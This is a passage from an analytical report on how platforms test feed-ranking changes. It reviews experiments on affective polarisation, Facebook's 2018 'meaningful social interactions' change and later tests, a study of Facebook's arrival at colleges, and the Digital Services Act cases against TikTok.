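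Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. These posts made up about 10.6% of the feed on X. The extension moved them down for ten days in one experiment, which 727 people completed, and up in another, which 529 completed. Seeing fewer of them reduced affective polarisation by about 2.1 degrees on a feeling thermometer.

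The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and much longer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives:

- The first promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
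- The second did the same and also demoted insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected people in both parties to value.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

The five feeds together lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees, roughly its average rise over two and a half years in the United States. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, political knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

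The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. If none of the feeds had any effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The polarisation result is still fairly credible, because the estimates for all five feeds are in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size. The sample is a weaker point. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, but people who stay in a six-month study may react differently from other people. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

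The experiment also shows why a platform should measure several outcomes at once. The feed with added news worsened people's reported experience of social media by 0.068 standard deviations, and the feed that challenged stereotypes worsened it by 0.064. But adding news was one of the two changes that significantly reduced polarisation. The other change promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, and it didn't significantly worsen people's experience. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a calmer feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

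An ordinary staged test can detect effects this small if the platform asks users the right questions. A simple comparison would need about 21,500 survey answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.027 standard deviations. At our platform's 1% stage, fewer than one in 200 people with the new ranking would have to answer.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Length | Affective polarisation |
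|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down | 727 on X | 10 days | Down 2.1 degrees |
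| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X | 6 months | Down 1.5 degrees |

All these experiments changed what people saw far more than what they thought. Where attitudes moved, the average effects were small. An eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky also found a strong effect on content (Northwestern University, 2026). Ranking by engagement amplified toxic political posts, and a simple redesign reduced that amplification without spoiling people's enjoyment.

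Whether an experiment reduced polarisation seems to depend partly on what the change to the feed targeted. On X, moving hostile posts down reduced polarisation, while switching between the two standard feeds left it unchanged, so the platform can't be the whole explanation. A chronological feed alters many things at once, and on Facebook it brought less incivility but more untrustworthy content, so its effects may have partly cancelled out. The length of the experiments doesn't explain the difference, since one found an effect after ten days and others found none after three months.

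The experiments also differ in how much relevant content participants saw. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw 158 posts a day on average, about 17 of them hostile in the relevant sense. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, around half of all posts on X were political, so a change in ranking could affect much more political content there than on Facebook, where 3.9% of content linked to political news. But a larger change in exposure doesn't guarantee a clearer result. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite two experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. One reduced polarisation, and the other increased animosity towards other groups.

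The X experiment shows that the choice of outcome matters, because the same people, in the same weeks, changed their views on current issues but not their feelings about the parties. An effect on partisanship and polarisation as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could also have gone undetected, because the margin of error for switching X's algorithm on was about 0.035 standard deviations for an index of the two.

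The effect of an experiment's timing is the hardest to judge. Nobody has tested the same ranking change on the same platform in both calm and turbulent years, so researchers can't separate the effect of an election from that of the feed. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the 2020 experiments, because Facebook and Instagram have changed too much.

None of the ranking experiments found a significant effect on wellbeing. This is only weakly reassuring, because *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that Facebook use as a whole lowers wellbeing. The harm may come more from how much people use a platform, or from comparing themselves with others, than from the order of political posts.

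### One changed feed among millions

Every experiment in the table changed the feeds of scattered individuals. Their friends, the politicians they follow and the journalists they read still had feeds with the usual ranking. This is another case of interference, but here the outcome concerns society as well as individuals.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the problem to testing whether high demand causes blackouts. If engineers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. The treated and control substations have the same outcome in both cases, so the engineers would wrongly conclude that demand has no effect.

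Political hostility could also spread between people, as extra posts did in Trencséni's simulations. Suppose a person's polarisation falls by half a degree for every degree it falls among the people around them. A feed that lowers one person's polarisation by 1.5 degrees would then lower everyone's by 3 degrees at full release. Stray and colleagues expect full release to have a larger effect than their experiment, both for this reason and because creators and politicians might post more constructively if that brought them an audience. Their extension also didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

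The experiment can't confirm this expectation, though it is reasonable. Some creators might learn to write hostile posts in a compassionate tone that passes the classifier. Some users might also leave for other platforms. Guess and colleagues found that people given a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

Individual tests can also overstate an intervention's effect at scale. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of notes that users add to misleading posts. Experiments have found that such fact-checks reduce sharing, but a model of how misinformation spreads predicted that the notes would hardly change what people see, because influential accounts spread much of the misinformation before a note appears. Later observations supported the prediction.

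Bak-Coleman and colleagues regard such problems as "fundamental barriers to meaningful causal inference". This is too strong if it means that the experiments taught us nothing, because they measured fairly well how a different feed affects one person while everybody else's stays the same, which is one part of the full-release effect. But a null result for individuals doesn't show that an algorithm has no effect on a society. To measure that wider effect better, Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend assigning whole networks of friends and family to the same condition, and combining experiments with models and long-term observation.

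### What people would pay if everyone left

Economists have found a way to measure part of the gap between changing one person's situation and changing everyone's. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them. A student might say how much money they would need to give up Instagram for four weeks. For some students, the researchers then drew an amount at random and made a real offer only if the student's answer implied they would accept, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

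They asked about three situations, and *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the average answers of people who used each platform:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves for four weeks | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student leaves, and the researchers ask others at the university to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

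Both platforms look valuable in the first row, but the last row shows that the average user would pay to be rid of them if everyone else left too. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use something they would rather did not exist because being the only one without it is worse. Among Instagram users who wanted the platform gone but stayed, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40% for TikTok. Students who did not use TikTok wanted it gone even more, and 83% would have paid something to remove it.

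The first and last rows differ by $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. This difference measures how much the value of leaving depends on whether others leave. When scattered people give up a platform for an experiment, they miss out because others are still on it, so the experiment could find little benefit to wellbeing even if everyone would be happier without the platform.

The exact amounts call for caution because the students were predicting how they would feel, and willingness to pay is not the same as wellbeing. College students may also depend on their classmates' habits more than other people do. The answers for TikTok are not fully consistent either, since 60% of its users put a negative value on having it at their university, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. That figure was 5% for a maps app, which has no social side, so students don't give this answer about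 every app.

A platform could ask similar questions about a ranking change by letting users try the new comment weight for a week. It could then ask how much they would need to be paid to keep it if only they had it, and how much if everyone at their university had it too. A large difference between the two amounts would be an early warning that the ordinary A/B test misses something people care about. The survey wouldn't capture changes that users can't foresee, such as how creators will respond. The platform could check the answers by switching all students at some randomly chosen universities to the new ranking and surveying them again a few months later.

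## Evidence from past releases

In January 2018, Facebook released a ranking change much like our comment weight. It promoted "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and counted comments for far more than likes. The effects of a full release like this one include how publishers and politicians respond, which the experiments described so far mostly leave out. But a full release leaves few people on the old ranking for comparison, and outsiders have had to infer the effects from leaked documents and public data.

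### How Facebook scored meaningful interactions

The fullest account is *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, two Wall Street Journal reporters who reviewed leaked internal documents in 2021. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change would improve wellbeing, because research suggested that watching videos passively was worse for people than interacting with friends. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

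The documents also describe a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. According to a CNN report, the company devised the new metric that December and launched it early the next year. That schedule left little time for a test long enough to show how publishers would respond.

Facebook measured success in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It revised the point values over time. By September 2020, an emoji reaction was worth 0 to 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

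If our platform ranked posts directly by likes and comments with these weights, the holiday photo in the earlier example would score 0.40 and the insult to the football team 0.96.

### What Facebook learned, and when

Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had worked on the main engagement measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly rose. Users also found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

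Signs of harm arrived between the summer of 2018 and April 2019:

| Date | Signal | Kind of harm | Test that could have shown it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | In repeated surveys, many users said their feeds had got worse | Worse experience for users | Ordinary A/B test with a survey |
| Autumn 2018 | BuzzFeed complained that its most divisive posts spread best | Response by a worldwide publisher | Two-sided test, though only in part |
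| April 2019 | Parties in several countries told Facebook that attacks paid off | Response by national producers | Whole countries on different rankings for months |
| April 2019 | A data scientist warned that harmful posts went viral before Facebook could catch them | Spread from user to user | Test that randomises whole communities |

An ordinary test could have detected at least part of the first harm before launch if Facebook had surveyed people on both rankings and treated their answers as a guardrail metric. The August tests could show a success while the surveys showed a problem, because people may use a feed more often but like it less.

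In his complaint, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Videos and articles on self-care or animals did much worse.

BuzzFeed has a worldwide audience, so none of the test designs covered earlier could have measured this pressure well. A two-sided test could still have shown how smaller publishers respond.

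Political parties suit a regional test better because their voters live in one country. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement and that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

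If Facebook had introduced the change in some randomly chosen countries and kept the old ranking in others, it could have compared the tone of party posts in the two groups. A shift from 50% to 80% is easy to detect. Under the earlier sample-size formula, adapted to common outcomes, about 36 posts from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting it, if the posts were independent. Facebook had the posts, so it could also have checked the Polish team's estimate by counting them, but Hagey and Horwitz don't report that it did.

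### Facebook's reply

A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, the company's vice president of engineering, said that people would find ways to exploit any such optimisation and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage. In the company's public reply, *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and pointed out that a company can reject a researcher's idea for good reasons. He did not mention the point weights, the user surveys or the parties' reports.

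Facebook's message to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, defends the 2018 change more directly. It argues that polarisation in the United States began to rise long before social media and has fallen in some other countries where social media is popular. It also puts the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at about 0.05%.

These are reasonable answers to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. But a ranking can lead parties to post more attacks even if polarisation has other, larger causes. The figure for hate speech also doesn't show whether the ranking had this effect, because most attacks on political opponents are not hate speech.

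### Removing the reshare boost

In the spring of 2020, Facebook weakened a part of the formula that staff called "downstream MSI" for posts about civic matters and health. It raised a post's score if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. Early tests had shown that reducing this boost helped to limit false content.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. She reported in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to a test but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Engagement, which MSI measured, was therefore the guardrail metric for a change meant to reduce harm.

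Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal note, describes a broader test in countries that the company considered at risk of violence. Software that recognised civic posts missed many of them in these countries, so staff wanted measures that applied to all posts. They planned to test three for a month, each on 1% of users, with another 1% as a control group:

- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares;
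- showing fewer posts that had already been reshared at least twice;
- removing the downstream boost for all topics.

The planned metrics included inflammatory content and misinformation as well as MSI and the number of visits. This set is much better than engagement alone, but a test on 1% of users would probably understate the benefit of a change. Suppose a change halves the chance that each feed shows a reshared post, and the post has to appear in three feeds in turn to reach a certain group. After a full release, it would reach that group an eighth as often. In the test, usually only the last of the three feeds has the change, so the treatment group sees the post half as often. The test would capture a larger share of the engagement lost from showing fewer posts, so weighing that loss against the benefit would be biased against the change.

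### The limits of leaked documents

A former employee chose which documents to leak, and journalists chose which to quote. Gizmodo, which published some of them, calls them "unfiltered, if fragmented". The documents can show that staff knew about a problem by a certain date. They are less useful for judging how common the problem was, because nobody outside the company knows how many publishers or parties noticed no change, or how many internal notes contradicted these documents.

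The people who complained also had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its negative campaign. The parties made their reports shortly before the European Parliament elections of May 2019, when the parties had other reasons to attack one another. The explanation is more plausible because similar complaints came from several countries, and it fits the models of creators who compete for exposure. However, the documents contain no comparison with parties whose voters had the old ranking.

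Figures from outside the company have the same weakness. Hagey and Horwitz cite research that found a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over the 15 months after clashes about Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before the ranking change, and the clashes alone could have caused the rise. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that Facebook's change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

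Reuning and colleagues compared Facebook posts by local parties in the United States. They concluded that ranking changes might have doubled the total shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although Democrats posted more often. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, the researchers found the cause difficult to determine. The shift began towards the end of 2018, many months after Facebook announced the new ranking.

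### Explore Feed in six countries

Facebook tested a way to show people more posts from friends. On 19 October 2017, it moved posts by publishers, businesses, charities and political parties out of the main feed in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka (Global Voices, *Facebook's 'Explore Feed' Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups*, 2017). These posts went into a separate Explore Feed unless their owners paid to promote them. According to Netimperative, Facebook said that it would measure how people engaged with videos and other posts, and that it had no plans for a worldwide release.

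The effects on publishers appeared within days. According to The Slovak Spectator (2017), Filip Struhárik, an editor at the Slovak newspaper Denník N, reported that the unpaid reach of several major news sites had fallen by two-thirds. In Serbia, investigative journalist Stevan Dojcinovic wrote in *Hey, Mark Zuckerberg* that the change had crippled the source of more than half of his site's monthly page views. Quartz's *Facebook's power to undermine democracy is getting stronger* reports that some Cambodian charities and news outlets lost up to 60% of their traffic while the government was cracking down on them. The press freedom organisation RSF complained that Facebook had given the six countries no warning.

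A fall in reach didn't always mean an equal fall in readers. About 40% of Denník N's readers had long come from Facebook, so if two-thirds of them had left, the paper would have lost more than a quarter of its audience. Its traffic was only 3% lower in November than a year earlier and nearly 6% lower in December, according to figures from Struhárik in Pixel Envy's *On the Receiving End of Being De-Prioritized in Facebook’s News Feed*. Some smaller sites lost far more. A platform that measured only reach would have overestimated the harm to Denník N, and it would have missed the harm to those smaller sites if it had averaged over all publishers.

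Facebook ended its Explore Feed test on 1 March 2018 (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*). In *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, Mosseri (2018), the company's head of News Feed, wrote that Facebook ended it because people in the test were less satisfied with what they saw and the separate feeds hadn't helped them connect with friends and family. He acknowledged complaints that the test had made important information harder to find, and promised to change how Facebook chose places for tests.

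The test achieved its basic purpose by keeping an unpopular design from spreading further. It also revealed losses to publishers that a small test would have missed. If 5% of a publisher's audience had received the Explore Feed, a two-thirds drop in reach among them would have reduced the publisher's total reach by only about 3%.

But people in six countries bore all of the harm for more than four months, although the loss of reach was visible in the first week. A stopping rule based on publishers' traffic could have ended the test in October. Mosseri's post also gives no figures and no comparison with similar countries. That comparison would have been valuable by January, when Facebook's move to meaningful social interactions (MSI) also began to change feeds.

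### Reducing political content in steps

Facebook released its next major change of this kind more gradually. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, a company post with updates until 2025, give the sequence:

1. In February 2021, Facebook temporarily reduced political content for a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States.
2. In August, it announced an extension to Costa Rica, Ireland, Spain and Sweden. In some tests, it also gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and more to predicted negative feedback.
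3. In October, it extended the tests to more countries, which it did not name.
4. In July 2022, it announced that it had made the changes worldwide.
5. In January 2025, it began to reverse them.

Facebook judged the tests by surveying users. It reported "positive results" in August 2021, and in May 2022 it said that people with the change saw less content they did not find valuable. It published no figures. It warned publishers that their traffic might fall but did not report whether it did. CJR's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* (2021) points out that Facebook hadn't explained what counted as political, so a publisher writing about climate change couldn't know whether the test affected it.

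| | Explore Feed | Reduction of political content |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Users across six countries | A small percentage of users in four countries |
| Length | Just over four months | 17 months until the worldwide release |
| Facebook's main measure | Satisfaction and connection with friends | Whether users valued what they saw |
| Stated result | Worse, so Facebook ended it | Better, so Facebook expanded it |
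| Main costs | Publishers, charities and small businesses lost reach | News publishers and politicians lost reach |

Releasing an unproven change to a few users at first meant that fewer people were exposed to it, but the early stages could not show how publishers and politicians would respond to a full release.

Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, estimated what happened to Italian politicians. He collected 2.5 million Facebook posts by 901 accounts from January 2021 to November 2025 and used software to find dates when their reach changed abruptly. For members of parliament who had won seats in both 2018 and 2022, average views per post changed as follows:

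| Period | Average views per post |
|---|---|
| January to September 2021 | 53,368 |
| September 2021 to December 2022 | 26,079 |
| January 2023 to March 2025 | 14,869 |
| From March 2025 | 34,918 |

Reach fell by 72% from the first period to the third. The first drop came about ten months before Facebook announced the worldwide release, so Italians were probably part of a test that Facebook had not publicly linked to Italy. Giglietto connects this drop with the expansion of October 2021, but his estimated date for it, 19 September, is more than three weeks earlier. The second drop followed an election campaign, when interest in politics would have faded anyway. Giglietto also has no comparison group of non-political pages, so the policy may not have caused the full 72% drop.

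His results for 146 "extremist" accounts show that average views per post can be misleading. These accounts mostly criticised vaccines, mainstream media and established institutions. Their views per post fell by 24% between the first and third periods, but they posted 61.5% more often, so their total weekly reach rose by 13.7%. The re-elected members of parliament posted less, and their total reach fell by 80%. By the third period, the extremist accounts together had more weekly views than any of the three groups of politicians.

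The extremist accounts' posting rose even further after Facebook reversed the policy, to 140% above its starting level, so something besides an attempt to make up for the reduction must have contributed. A guardrail metric based on views per post would have shown a success while these accounts were reaching more people in total.

### News before and after the change

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) add a comparison group in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, and nearly 400,000 posts by 21 other pages, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. They used the number of reactions to a post as a proxy for how many people saw it.

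Reactions to news on Facebook fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. News organisations had not cut back on posting, and visits to some of their websites remained fairly stable. The researchers therefore attribute the fall to Facebook's ranking.

Their method is a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Because they work with ratios, they divide instead:

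relative effect = (news after ÷ news before) ÷ (other pages after ÷ other pages before)

If reactions to both kinds of page had halved because people were leaving Facebook, the ratio would be 1, meaning no effect on news in particular. The overall figures give a ratio of about 0.22 ÷ 1.78 = 0.12, which would mean that news received about 88% fewer reactions than it would have without the changes.

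This calculation depends on the parallel trends assumption, that reactions to news and to other pages would have changed in the same proportion if Facebook had left the ranking alone. Talaga and colleagues found no significant difference between the two trends before 2021 (p = 0.42), which is reassuring but can't establish what would have happened afterwards. The calculation also depends on the other pages being unaffected by the change, which is doubtful. Feed space is limited, so if Facebook removed news, posts from Netflix or Walmart may have taken its place. This is interference again, and it would make 88% an overestimate.

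The size of the measured drop in reactions also depends on the starting point. News posts received an average of 2,397 reactions between April 2020 and March 2021, a period that included a presidential election and much of the pandemic. The average fell to about 520 after June 2023, a drop of 78%. Compared with the average of 1,551 just before April 2020, the drop is about 66%.

The fall is harder to link to particular decisions. The researchers used software to find the dates when reactions changed, then looked for nearby announcements by Facebook. They found two significant drops while Facebook was reducing political content, one in spring 2022, as it was extending its tests, and one in summer 2023, after it had taken steps to avoid showing several political posts in a row. But their list had 399 announcements over about nine years, or one every eight days, so almost any date would have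 been close to one. The second drop also happened around the time of Facebook's ban on news in Canada.

The reversal is useful evidence because, if Facebook's policy had reduced the reach of news and politics, ending it should have increased that reach. Average reactions to American news rose from 633 to 1,193 around the end of 2024. The estimated date of the increase is 9 December, a month before Facebook announced the reversal, although the announcement falls within the margin of error. The presidential election and inauguration could explain some of the increase, but they are less likely to explain the rise among Italian politicians in March 2025. Together, the two studies make a strong case that the policy substantially reduced the reach of news and politics, although the exact size of the reduction remains uncertain.

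Neither study can show whether users were better or worse off. They may have been happier with fewer political posts, as Facebook's surveys suggested, or they may have known less about public affairs. Low-quality news outlets lost the most reactions, which many people would count as a benefit. Facebook could have studied these effects by surveying people in countries that received the change early and in countries that received it late, but it did not publish a full list of these countries.

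### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early release allowed a comparison between colleges that had access to the site and colleges that did not yet have it. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread to other American colleges in stages. At first, only students with an email address from a participating college could join. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used the staggered dates to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

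Researchers matched the dates when Facebook reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health from 2000 to 2008. They combined the answers about depression, anxiety and related problems into an index of poor mental health. They then compared how the index changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how it changed at colleges that didn't have it yet.

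Suppose the index rises from 50 to 53 at a college that receives Facebook in 2004, and from 46 to 47 at one that doesn't receive it until late 2005. The estimated effect while only the first college has access is 3 − 1 = 2. Because the method compares changes, neither the first college's higher starting level nor a national event that makes all students equally anxious affects the estimate.

Facebook's arrival raised the index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues put at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The effects seem to have come largely from students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers, since they were stronger among those more likely to do so.

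As with news posts, the estimate requires parallel trends, so it would be wrong if mental health was already getting worse faster at selective colleges, which got Facebook earlier. The researchers found no sign of this in the years before Facebook arrived. Some other change could still have contributed, but only if it reached the colleges on nearly the same schedule as Facebook.

Staggered dates create a further problem if effects grow over time. Suppose a third college receives Facebook in 2005 and its index rises by 2. If analysts compare it with the college that received Facebook in 2004, where the index is still rising by 1 a year because of Facebook, they will estimate an effect of 1 instead of 2. Braghieri and colleagues obtained similar results with newer methods that exclude colleges that already have Facebook from the control group.

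Whole groups of friends received Facebook together, so the study's estimate includes any effect on students who stayed off the site but lived among people who used it. Most of the field experiments could not capture such effects.

But the study measures the arrival of a social network, not a change to its ranking. All the colleges in the comparison had Facebook by the end of 2005, and Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006. Until then, students mostly looked at one another's profiles. We therefore can't apply the estimate to our comment weight, or even to Facebook today.

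A past study's design is easier to reuse than its numerical result. A platform that releases a ranking change to whole countries or universities in stages could randomize their order and survey people in all of them before the first stage. Analysts would then not need to assume that early and late places would otherwise have changed in the same way, because any difference in their trends could come only from chance or the ranking change.

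## Legal duties and the ethics of live testing

A platform that randomises which countries or universities receive a ranking change first is experimenting on people who mostly don't know about it. European and British laws now require large platforms to assess some changes before release, but they give little guidance on how to run the tests or who should face the risk of a harmful change.

### What the Digital Services Act requires before release

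The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) reserves its strictest duties for very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of the Council of the EU's text requires them to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. Platforms must also assess the risks before deploying any functionality "likely to have a critical impact" on them.

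The assessment has to consider how recommender systems influence each risk. The Act's introductory text adds that platforms should look at legal content that contributes to a risk. The hostile posts on our invented platform could therefore matter under the Act even if most of them are legal.

Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they find. It lists "testing and adapting" recommender systems among the measures a platform may take "where applicable". The Act therefore doesn't require A/B tests, and it sets no treatment share, length or stopping rule for them. But a platform would struggle to show that a measure is effective without testing it in some way.

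Platforms must keep the supporting documents for each assessment for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. According to the introductory text, these documents should include data from tests of algorithms. Platforms should also test their assumptions with the groups that a risk affects most, for example through surveys. An independent auditor must check each platform's compliance every year.

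It is unclear how these duties apply to a change like our comment weight. The Act does not define "critical impact", and a new weight adds no button or page that users would recognise as a functionality. Yet at full release it more than doubles the number of hostile posts people see. The platform would also struggle to foresee this impact, because an assessment based only on its 5% test would greatly understate the increase.

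The Act also leaves open whether a test on 1% of users counts as deployment. On a platform with 45 million EU users, such a test would reach 450,000 people. The safest reading is that the platform should complete the assessment before the first live stage. It would then have to rely on simulations, past releases and consultation with affected groups, and could revise the assessment after each stage.

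### TikTok Lite

TikTok Lite, a separate version of the TikTok app, launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Its rewards programme let people earn points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and exchange the points for vouchers. According to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*, TikTok said that only verified adults could earn rewards, for up to an hour of videos a day, and that it capped daily rewards at the equivalent of one euro.

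The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) describes the Commission's concern that TikTok had launched the programme without properly assessing its risks, especially its addictive effect. The Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. TikTok then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case.

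The case is relevant to staged releases even though the rewards programme was not a ranking change. The Commission acted when the programme was available in only two of the EU's 27 countries, so a platform can't assume that a small launch is exempt. The limits on age, time and money may have reduced the harm, but they did not replace an assessment of whether the programme was addictive.

The case ended with commitments, so there was no ruling on what counts as a critical impact or on whether a platform needs an assessment before a test on a random 1% of users.

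### The 2026 findings against TikTok

The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February, July and November 2026. The company can challenge these findings before any final decision, and all of them were still preliminary in November.

The February findings concern addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

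Platforms already log night-time use and app openings, so they could add both to any A/B test as guardrail metrics. This is worth doing even for changes meant to help, because the sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied kept people up later.

The July findings concern the protection of minors, while those of 6 November concern "rabbit holes" in the For You feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Each video may be harmless on its own. Even a small test can therefore reveal this loop only if the platform measures how often similar videos follow one another in each person's feed.

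In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that, according to officials, investigators obtained internal documents, examined roughly 20,000 videos and consulted specialists in mental health and system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

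Officials said they had to keep their testing methods secret so that platforms could not adapt to them. This makes sense for enforcement, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results. An analysis of the feed's content can also establish repetition more easily than harm to mental health. TikTok could test the effect on wellbeing more directly by randomly giving some users a more varied feed and surveying both groups.

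TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company also pointed to its safety record and the controls it gives users, but the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) contains no test results. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

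The Commission wants TikTok to stop choosing videos based on viewing time, rely more on what users say they want, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly. In September, it also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

Dropping viewing time as a ranking signal would itself be a large change. Unless explicit preferences replaced it, likes, comments and shares would gain influence, and creators might respond by provoking more comments. TikTok would therefore need to test the remedy as carefully as any other change.

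### What platforms disclose about their tests

Very large platforms publish yearly reports on their risk assessments and audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, compare how 12 services covered age checks, generative AI, scams and the EU's guidelines on minors. They caution that the reports don't show whether companies are keeping users safe.

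The figures in the reports often describe a company's activity instead of its results. For example, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but it was unclear what share of all AI-generated videos this covered.

TikTok's 2025 report has a similar problem in its treatment of rabbit holes. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok's report does not state how much repetition the company allows. It also rates a broad category of engagement problems only as a whole, putting the risk at medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

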